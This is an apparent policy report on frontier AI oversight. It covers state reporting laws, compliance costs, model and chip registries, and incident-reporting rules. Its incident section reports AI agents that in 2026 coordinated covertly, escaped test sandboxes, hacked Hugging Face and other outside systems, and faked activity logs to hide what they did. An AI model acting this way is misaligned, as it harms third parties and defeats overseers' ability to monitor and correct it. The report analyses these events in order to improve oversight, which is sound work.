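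Exempting models that never leave the company is harder to justify. A developer must publish a transparency report when it gives outsiders access to a model. New York and Illinois don't count access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can share it with testing partners without publishing a report. Large developers must still send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but smaller ones need not. Suppose a laboratory is funded by investors, has no product to sell, and uses a model trained with 10²⁷ operations to speed up its own research. Under the state laws, it would not have to give anyone a risk assessment, and officials would hear from it only after a serious incident. A revenue test meant to spare small businesses also exempts this laboratory, which may be one of the developers that officials most need to know about.

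### Regulating the company or the model

That laboratory is relevant to a wider disagreement about whether the law should apply to models or to the companies that make them. The state laws do some of both. A company becomes subject to them by training one large model, but its framework has to cover only those of its models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

One argument for regulating the company rather than a single training run is that a finished model is the product of many experiments. CSIS notes that hundreds preceded the final training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that its developer said had cost only about $6 million. A rule that covers only one run misses the rest. Much of what officials want to know also concerns the company as a whole, including who guards the weights, who can stop a release, and how staff use AI in research. A company-level rule could cover every model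 the company makes, including small ones distilled from a large one, and would be harder to escape by splitting training into pieces. Spending and revenue appear in accounts that auditors already check, whereas a compute total comes from the developer's own records.

Critics of company-level rules reply that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A retailer with billions in sales could train one modest model, while a laboratory with no sales could train a very powerful one. A company can also move its research into a partly owned venture, so a company-level rule needs careful provisions on affiliates. The company that trained a model may go bankrupt while thousands of people keep using the model. Officials deciding about a release also need test results for that version, which a description of the company's general practices won't provide.

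A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, combines a threshold for the model with a threshold for the developer. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous year. The $100 million test would include a laboratory that spends heavily but has no revenue, and the low $5 million threshold would include its cheaper models. Researchers who fine-tune a single small model would stay exempt.

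Research spending is probably the better test for deciding which companies report. Those companies would then be asked for separate documents on their practices and on each important model, since the two cover different information. The state laws already separate these documents. To match the rest of this design, they would need to add a research spending test or substitute it for the revenue test, and extend the framework to a covered company's smaller models where those have dangerous abilities.

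### What reporting costs a company

Some costs are fixed each year, however many models a company makes. It has to write and review a framework, set up an incident procedure and a channel for staff complaints, and, in Illinois, pay an auditor. Other costs recur with each model, mainly for risk assessments and the transparency report. Smaller developers spread the fixed costs over fewer models, which is the main economic reason to exempt them.

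Companies would do most of the testing behind the reports even without the law, so only the extra work counts as a cost of reporting. Supporters of SB 53 called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the final analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The bill's text supports their claim, because a company can meet the transparency duty with the system card it already publishes.

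The Commerce Department's notice estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. That is about 333 hours per company, or two months of one employee's time, if 15 companies report, and 1,000 hours per company if five do. Each quarter, companies would have emailed the department about large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answered its questions in writing within 30 days. The department did not break the estimate down by task, and it placed the survey under an existing approval for industrial surveys without revising that programme's overall cost estimate. The 5,000 hours cover only paperwork, since the rule asked for the results of safety tests but did not require companies to run any.

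Critics consider official figures of this kind too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed for the Commerce rule and for new Californian privacy rules. The models consistently predicted much higher figures than the official ones, according to the version posted on the forum LessWrong as *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*. The exercise gives some reason to doubt the official figures, but the models had no records of real filings to work from.

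An estimate for New York has the same weakness. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document posted from a session with Claude, estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for later years. It appears to describe the act before its final amendments. Its upper figure is more than eight times the Commerce average for 15 companies, so it can still serve as a deliberately high input for the calculation below.

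The European estimates are larger, but they measure the cost of complying with substantive restrictions, not the cost of reporting. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the European Commission's impact assessment predicted that the AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, and an earlier study for the Commission put the increase at up to 17%. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and school admissions, and their makers must meet standards for data, accuracy and human oversight. Most of the cost comes from changing the product to meet those standards. Applying the 17% to a $100 million training run would put the cost of reporting at $17 million, which the estimates don't support.

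### The cost as a share of revenue

If an hour of skilled staff time costs $200 including overheads, the high figure of 2,800 hours comes to $560,000. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for running their programmes. If each state's office cost $2 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each company would pay $400,000 per state, bringing its total to $1.36 million. A smaller developer that owes only the short report and incident reports is assumed to spend 300 hours, or $60,000, and pay no state charge. The last column multiplies everything by ten to allow for Illinois's audit and for errors in these assumptions.

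| Company | Annual revenue | Assumed cost | Share of revenue | Share if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | $1.36 million | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| Developer just over the revenue line | $510 million | $1.36 million | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| Start-up just over the compute line | $20 million | $60,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

For the large developer, the cost is negligible under any of these assumptions. A company just over the revenue line pays about forty times as large a share of its revenue, which would be noticeable at the tenfold figure. The smaller company's cost also depends on how states divide their charges. Both acts use the term "pro rata" but do not specify what the shares are proportional to. If charges were proportional to revenue, a company with $510 million would pay a small fraction of what a company with $20 billion pays. If they were divided equally, they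 would make up more than half of the smaller company's assumed cost.

Because the start-up pays its bills from investment, it makes more sense to compare the cost of reporting with the cost of its training run than with its revenue. At the chip speed used earlier in this report, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. Reporting adds 0.04% to that, which a company that can pay for the run can afford.

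These sums leave out burdens that are harder to price. A few senior safety researchers may have to answer the state's questions in the weeks before a launch, when the company can least spare them. A leaked filing could also reveal the company's plans to a rival. Still, the premise that visibility costs little holds up well for written reports, though the evidence consists of forecasts and assumptions. California could now replace these with actual figures by asking the companies that have begun filing what they spent.

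### What oversight costs a government

California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, according to a fiscal analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The money would pay for eight positions and outside consultants, and the department said it could not absorb the cost without new funds. A further $2.5 million was for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that is unrelated to receiving reports.

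The analysis estimated the cost of a July 2025 draft, under which the Attorney General would have received incident reports and audit summaries. The final law moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits. The last Senate analysis repeated the old figures, so California passed the law without a published cost estimate for the office that would administer most of it.

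The cheap system in the estimate would have had eight staff, made up of lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries. They could log reports, chase late ones and take a company to court, but the estimate included no laboratory for testing models. A government that also wants to check whether the reports are accurate will have to spend far more.

California planned to pay from general taxation. It has no counterpart to New York's charge on developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A charge protects the office from budget cuts and spares taxpayers, but it also means that a handful of companies finance their own overseer and will want to influence its size.

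### The burden of several state laws

Opponents of state regulation object that a company may soon have to satisfy dozens of different laws. CSIS reports that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in recent years. The White House wants a federal law that would override state laws it considers burdensome. If each state required different tests and documents, the costs above would multiply.

So far the laws on frontier models have moved closer together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as having "identical scopes", apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a Massachusetts bill uses them too. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies, calls the three state laws "substantially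 harmonized" and a de facto national standard. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding their own rules.

The remaining differences are mostly small. New York requires a new disclosure statement every two years and Illinois every year. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the other two allow 72 hours. The audit is the only expensive difference. A company can hardly keep a separate safety framework for Illinois, so the strictest state's rules will tend to become the standard everywhere.

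By the same rough figures, the present burden is at most 8,400 hours, or $1.68 million, if a company has to do all the work from scratch in each of the three states. That is about 0.33% of revenue for the company with $510 million in revenue. If the second and third states each added only a tenth of the first state's work, the total would be 3,360 hours, or $672,000. The true cost is probably closer to the lower figure, because a company can publish one framework that meets the strictest wording.

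The objection is more convincing as a prediction. Michigan's bill has different thresholds and a compulsory audit, and a few more bills like it would undo the convergence. The three states have also done little to recognise one another's filings. Each lets a company meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, but none extends this to reports made to another state. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits, so a federal law modelled on California's would not qualify there.

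## Registries of models and computing clusters

Even if every state asked for the same filings, each office would see only the companies that filed. Officials need a separate list of the companies that should have filed to identify those that didn't. Supplying that list is a registry's main contribution.

A registry needs some information from outside the companies it lists, because a developer that ignores a reporting law could also fail to register. Registry designers have therefore looked for others who might notice a missing entry, such as customers who buy models, cloud firms that rent out computers and exporters who sell chips.

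### What a list adds to reports

A registry can give each model a permanent identifier that later documents can cite. When Google updated Deep Think in early 2026, outsiders had to guess which model it ran on. If each version had had a registered number visible in the product, a reporter could have matched the product to its risk evaluation in minutes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices, which records an identifier, name, model and version for each device. Financial regulators use legal entity identifiers for companies in a similar way.

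Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register, a company that had reported a large training run or computing cluster would have had to email the department every quarter until it had reported nothing new seven times in a row. Officials would then have known which company to contact if an expected notice did not arrive.

### The proposal for a national registry

In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register large generative models above a threshold of size and capability. The threshold would be near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then advising OpenAI on policy, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

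Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry. Existing export-control law might allow the registry to start before Congress acted.

The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. A bank buying access to a model would have to ask for proof of registration, so a developer that hadn't registered could lose sales even if the government didn't know about it. This check works only for models that are sold, not for one that an investor-funded laboratory keeps in-house.

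A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures could lose its registration, which would take the model off the market. If officials can deregister a model only for such disclosures, the scheme is still a duty to inform. But an official alarmed by a model could keep rejecting its disclosures as inadequate, so the law would need to define "inadequate" narrowly and let developers appeal.

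Hadfield also co-wrote the more detailed design of 2024. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public release and ask for:

- the developer's identity and whether the model is open-source
- the number of parameters and a general description of the architecture
- the computing used in training and any later retraining
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the hardware, and the security standards protecting the model
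- test results, the model's functions and how the company monitors it after release

Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. They could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable member on each measure. A company that failed to register would face a fine set as a percentage of its turnover.

McKernon and colleagues leave out licensing and safety standards because they consider methods for evaluating AI too immature to support them. They deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off switches among the policies it could later support.

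### The registries that exist

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, runs two filing systems. The first began with rules announced in 2021 for recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a feed or an online shop. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers must now file within ten days of launch if their algorithm generates new content, could sway public opinion or could mobilise people. They give their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022.

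The second covers generative AI services for the public, under rules in force since August 2023. The regulator counted 302 services on file at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. In practice, a company waits for the regulator to accept its filing before launching the service. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval. In April 2025 the regulator began a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included apps that offered generative AI to the public without filing.

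China's algorithm filing mainly requires providers to inform the government, because they can file after launch. Its filing for generative services is in effect a licence. Both systems show that a large country can get hundreds of companies to register, but China built them mainly to manage public opinion. Because they cover public services, they provide little information about who is training the most capable models, and they leave out models that companies only use internally.

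The EU's database covers the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools. The Act requires each entry to give the system's trade name, its intended purpose and whether it is still on the market, as well as contact details, so McKernon and colleagues undersell the database slightly when they describe it as primarily a contact directory. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so few providers, if any, have to register yet, and a count of entries would mean little.

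The Act's more important provision for frontier models requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Commission can compile this list from the two-week notifications described earlier. The American state laws have no equivalent, since the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois will list developers but not their models.

New York City has had a narrower registry since a 2019 mayoral order. It covers algorithmic tools that city agencies use to make decisions, and at first recorded each tool's name, agency, start date, purpose and function. The city later added the type of model, its training data and whether it stores identifying information. This registry was easier to set up than a registry of private models, because the city was collecting information from its own agencies.

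### Following the chips

A government can also register the computing clusters used to train models. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have covered any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. The networking condition distinguishes clusters that can train one large model from collections of unconnected servers. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster would have had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department would have sent incomplete filings back for correction within 14 days. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

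Many developers rent their computers, so a list of cluster owners doesn't identify the users. Customer checks require cloud providers to find out who is renting and, ideally, who owns the renting company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

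A narrower version is already law. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, changed the conditions for selling certain chips to China through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must now describe the buyer's procedures for checking customers and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

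Officials could also track the chips themselves, using a register that lists each chip's serial number and owner and is updated at every sale. To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore within five milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away, too close to be in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. These checks would detect smuggled chips, but they wouldn't stop a Chinese company from using a chip in Singapore over the internet.

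The United States has already had reason to want a register of chip owners. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the Biden administration. Some exporters apparently took this to mean they could supply chips to Chinese companies outside China without a licence. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance that exporters still needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime. Officials could have looked up the number in a register of sales.

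### What the November 2026 rule makes visible

Until November 2026, American export controls applied to shipping chips but mostly not to renting them out. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this to official opinions from 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing fell outside the export rules. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

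"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. For each chip, engineers multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The threshold in the abandoned cluster proposal was about 100,000 H100s, some 130 times as many. So the bureau will learn about fairly modest computing operations, but only where the customers come from certain countries.

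Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they comply, the applications will give the bureau its first substantial list of foreign data centres renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Suppliers must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts American-owned companies there in return for reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau could use these reports to assemble a partial record of who holds advanced chips in the five countries.

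Officials learn nothing from the rule about a cluster in Texas that serves American customers. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, so officials may not hear about chips that a company says it uses to rank products or videos. Although the rule produces useful information, it is a substantive restriction because the bureau can refuse the licence.

Congress has considered a firmer legal basis. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl.

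| Measure | What officials learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by US cluster owners | Location and power of large clusters | Proposed in 2024, then abandoned |
| Identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers | Who rents, and who trains large models | Proposed in 2024 |
| Remote-user lists for certain chips sold to China | Intended users from eight places | Law since January 2026 |
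| Licences for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies | Data centres, customers and owners | Law since November 2026, open for comment |
| Reports on chips for US-owned companies in five countries | Shipments and recipients | Law since November 2026, open for comment |
| Location checks on exported chips | Rough position of each chip | Bill introduced in 2025 |

### What an official could infer from one entry

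Suppose a registry lists a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them, so 40% of that rate is a reasonable assumption for a large training run.

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The owner, or a tenant who rents the whole cluster, could therefore take about a month to train a model that crosses the threshold in the American state laws. If the cluster has been running for a year and nobody using it has filed as a frontier developer, an official has grounds to ask why. The main benefit of having both a cluster registry and a model registry is that each can expose gaps in the other.

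The entry also gives a rough upper limit on how much computation the cluster can do. At the same rate, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. If a company reported a run of 10²⁷ operations over that period and named only this cluster, the official could conclude that the company had probably used other machines too.

But the official can't see how the company divides the cluster between training new models and answering users' questions with existing ones:

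| Share used for training | Operations a second for training | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |
| 50% | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 58 days |
| 25% | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 116 days |
| 10% | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 289 days |

The same registry entry is consistent with a new frontier model arriving next month or next autumn. An official could ask how the company divides its chips between training and serving customers, but even an honest company might struggle to answer precisely. This is because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of trial answers, and the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. A cloud provider's records would help, because they show which customer held how many chips and for how long, but they would not show the training data or what the finished model can do.

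The Commerce proposal did not specify which number format to use when measuring a cluster against its threshold. An H100's exact maximum on 16-bit numbers is slightly below 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster in this example comes to about 9.9 × 10¹⁹, just under the threshold. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers also use in training, and by that measure the cluster is well over. A registry form would have to specify the format, or two owners of identical clusters could reach different conclusions about whether to register.

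### How registries go wrong

Entries go out of date quickly. If the owner of this cluster doubles it to 200,000 chips the week after a twice-yearly confirmation, the entry can stay wrong for almost six months, long enough for about twelve runs of 10²⁶ operations. Quarterly filing would halve the delay. A better rule would require an update whenever capacity changes by, say, 10%. Officials could also compare entries with electricity records. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. If a site registered as having 20,000 chips uses that much power, officials should visit it.

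Companies can also conceal who is behind an entry. One company may own the building, another the chips and a third the business that rents them out, and the tenant may be a new subsidiary. If a registry requires only the name of "the owner", companies can choose which name to give. The November rule is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but it relies on suppliers to identify that parent. Suppliers earn money from the sale, and they need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

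An operator can also divide its capacity so that each part falls below the threshold. The November rule adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to assess whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This advice is proper, but it means operators will design their networks partly around the threshold. Training spread across many distant sites is even harder to capture.

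Clusters abroad are a larger gap for any national registry. The Commerce proposal covered organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is a separate company, so an American developer might have kept a cluster there off the registry. Export controls reach further because they apply to American chips abroad, but they do little about a cluster of Chinese-made chips in China. Governments could exchange registry entries, as McKernon and colleagues suggest, if they trusted each other's checks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. Many entries from abroad would therefore probably be unverified.

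A more complete registry would also be a more attractive target for spies. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which buildings hold the most computing power, which companies are about to train large models and how they protect the results. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The same notice told companies to send their quarterly notifications by email. Hadfield and colleagues would limit the potential damage by keeping models and training data out of the registry. A government could go further and leave detailed security plans with the companies, where cleared inspectors could read them. This would make the registry less useful to a thief, but officials would also have less information in the first hours after a theft.

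## Incident reporting

Incident reports would let officials learn of events that a registry doesn't record. A registry can show that a company runs 100,000 chips, for example, but not that one of its models broke into someone else's servers last week. Legislators who want such reports have to decide which events count, whether to include near misses, who must report, how fast and to whom, and what protection those who report get.

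### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature defined these as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
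4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the New York and Illinois definitions are identical. They point out that the government learns little it would not hear anyway if a law covers only deaths and massive damage.

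The loss-of-control clause shows the problem, because it requires a report only if somebody is hurt. If a model copied itself to outside servers, or shut down a port's computers for a day, its developer would plainly have lost control of it but would not have to report this under the clause unless an injury followed. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model, the developer need not report the theft until it leads to an injury, which may happen years later or be impossible to trace. An escaped model that stole $900 million from banks would not meet the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. In all these cases, the developer would have to report only if the model had also deceived it.

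California's whistleblower rules define the same term more broadly. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, theft of a model's weights counts if it causes a loss of property, even if the model isn't a frontier model. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects. California therefore treats people who guard against such a theft as safety staff, but doesn't require their employer to report it.

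The EU's definition is broader and would cover the $900 million theft. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### The incidents of 2026

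The Hugging Face breach is the best test of these definitions because OpenAI has published a dated account of it. In May, models in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal software service, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. They also found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and the agents got out again. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to a hacking test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

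Nobody was hurt, so a duty to report depended on the deception clause. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. In August, OpenAI said some had tried to hide it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that there was deception.

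The exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The unauthorised messages had also begun during training, before that test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, which makes it seem a bigger obstacle than it is.

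The hardest condition is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that an attack with limited damage could meet it. But SB 53 includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among its routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The act doesn't specify how much the risk must increase, or compared with what. The August evidence strengthens the case that the incident had to be reported, but a company could still decide in good faith that it didn't.

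Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI published its full report 16 days later. Cal OES told Mission Local for a September article that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Other incidents were discovered in different ways. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching old logs. Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into a test, and identified 19 unauthorised events. OpenAI (2026) says two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest another lab's. At Irregular, a security firm that tests models, staff had left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, so an OpenAI model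 broke into the real one, which it wrongly treated as part of the exercise. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents.

| Incident | How it came to light | State definition | EU definition |
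|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Victim detected it; OpenAI traced it to its models | Arguable; Cal OES says no | Plausible, since agents took private data |
| Anthropic's three intrusions, from April | Anthropic searched its logs | No known injury | Depends on harm to the victims |
| Meta's unauthorised access | Meta disclosed it | No known injury | Depends on harm to the victims |
| UK institute's test, July | Institute's security monitoring | No injury | Unlikely, with no serious harm known |
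| Irregular's test | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | No injury; a mistake, not deception | Depends on harm to the website |
| German website, May | Press report in September | No known injury | Depends on harm to the website |

The EU column applies only if the Act covers these models. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Whether the Act covers that model matters to the inquiries the European Commission has since begun.

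No official incident report on any of these events is public. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a company could have filed one without the public knowing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

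A different definition of a reportable incident could have brought a warning. If California had required a report within 15 days whenever a model got out of its test environment, with or without harm, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. This assumes that what OpenAI's team noticed in late May counted as the company's knowledge. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 counted theft of weights and critical failures of a developer's controls as incidents if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

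Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. But a company that has come to expect escapes could stop reporting them because it no longer considers them "unexpected". Unauthorised access to a computer outside the test environment would be an easier criterion to check. Legislators could add theft of model weights, whatever its consequences, and let an agency adjust the list. Leaving the definition to an agency risks delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the US cyber-incident law of 2022 still lacked a settled definition after four years.

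### Near misses

Only one of SB 53's four incident clauses, the one on deception, can cover a near miss. Aviation collects far more near-miss reports, and began collecting them after a crash that such a report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew mistook permission to approach the airport for permission to descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

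The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA may not use one to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other recent violation, which gives pilots who break a rule a reason to report it promptly.

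AI regulators could copy the separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes. The American state laws do this only in part. In California, Cal OES receives reports and the Attorney General enforces the law, but Cal OES can pass reports to other state agencies. New York's law separates the two roles less, because the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Regulators could also reduce the penalty for a near miss that a company reports promptly, while leaving the company liable for any actual harm.

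Anonymity would be harder to give AI companies than pilots. Removing a name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model would often identify the company. Pilots also know that a controller or another crew may have seen the same near miss. An AI agent's escape may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs, so the developer has less reason to fear that someone else will report it first. Leniency would probably bring in more reports from AI companies, but far fewer than aviation receives.

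### Who must report

Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, though only large ones face fines if they don't. Members of the public may also report them. Hugging Face, as the victim, could have filed a report but was not required to.

Outside testers have no duty under the state laws either, which slows reporting. The British institute detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. Even if the event had been reportable in California, OpenAI's reporting period could not have started until then. Irregular could also have stayed silent without breaking SB 53. A law could require outside testers, and cloud providers that detect an escaped model on their machines, to notify the developer and the state within a day or two.

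### How fast, and to whom

California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be the police instead of Cal OES. The 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and loss of control counts as one only after it has injured somebody. The developer may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone that an escaped model is about to disable a hospital's equipment, unless the model has also deceived the developer.

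From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. This is stricter than California's rule, which counts from "discovering" an incident, because a company might take that to mean the end of its investigation. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California.

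The EU's AI Act requires makers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice gives signatories two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If the breach had qualified everywhere and all the laws had been in force, these would have been the deadlines:

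| Rules | Recipient | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code | AI Office | 5 days | 25 July |

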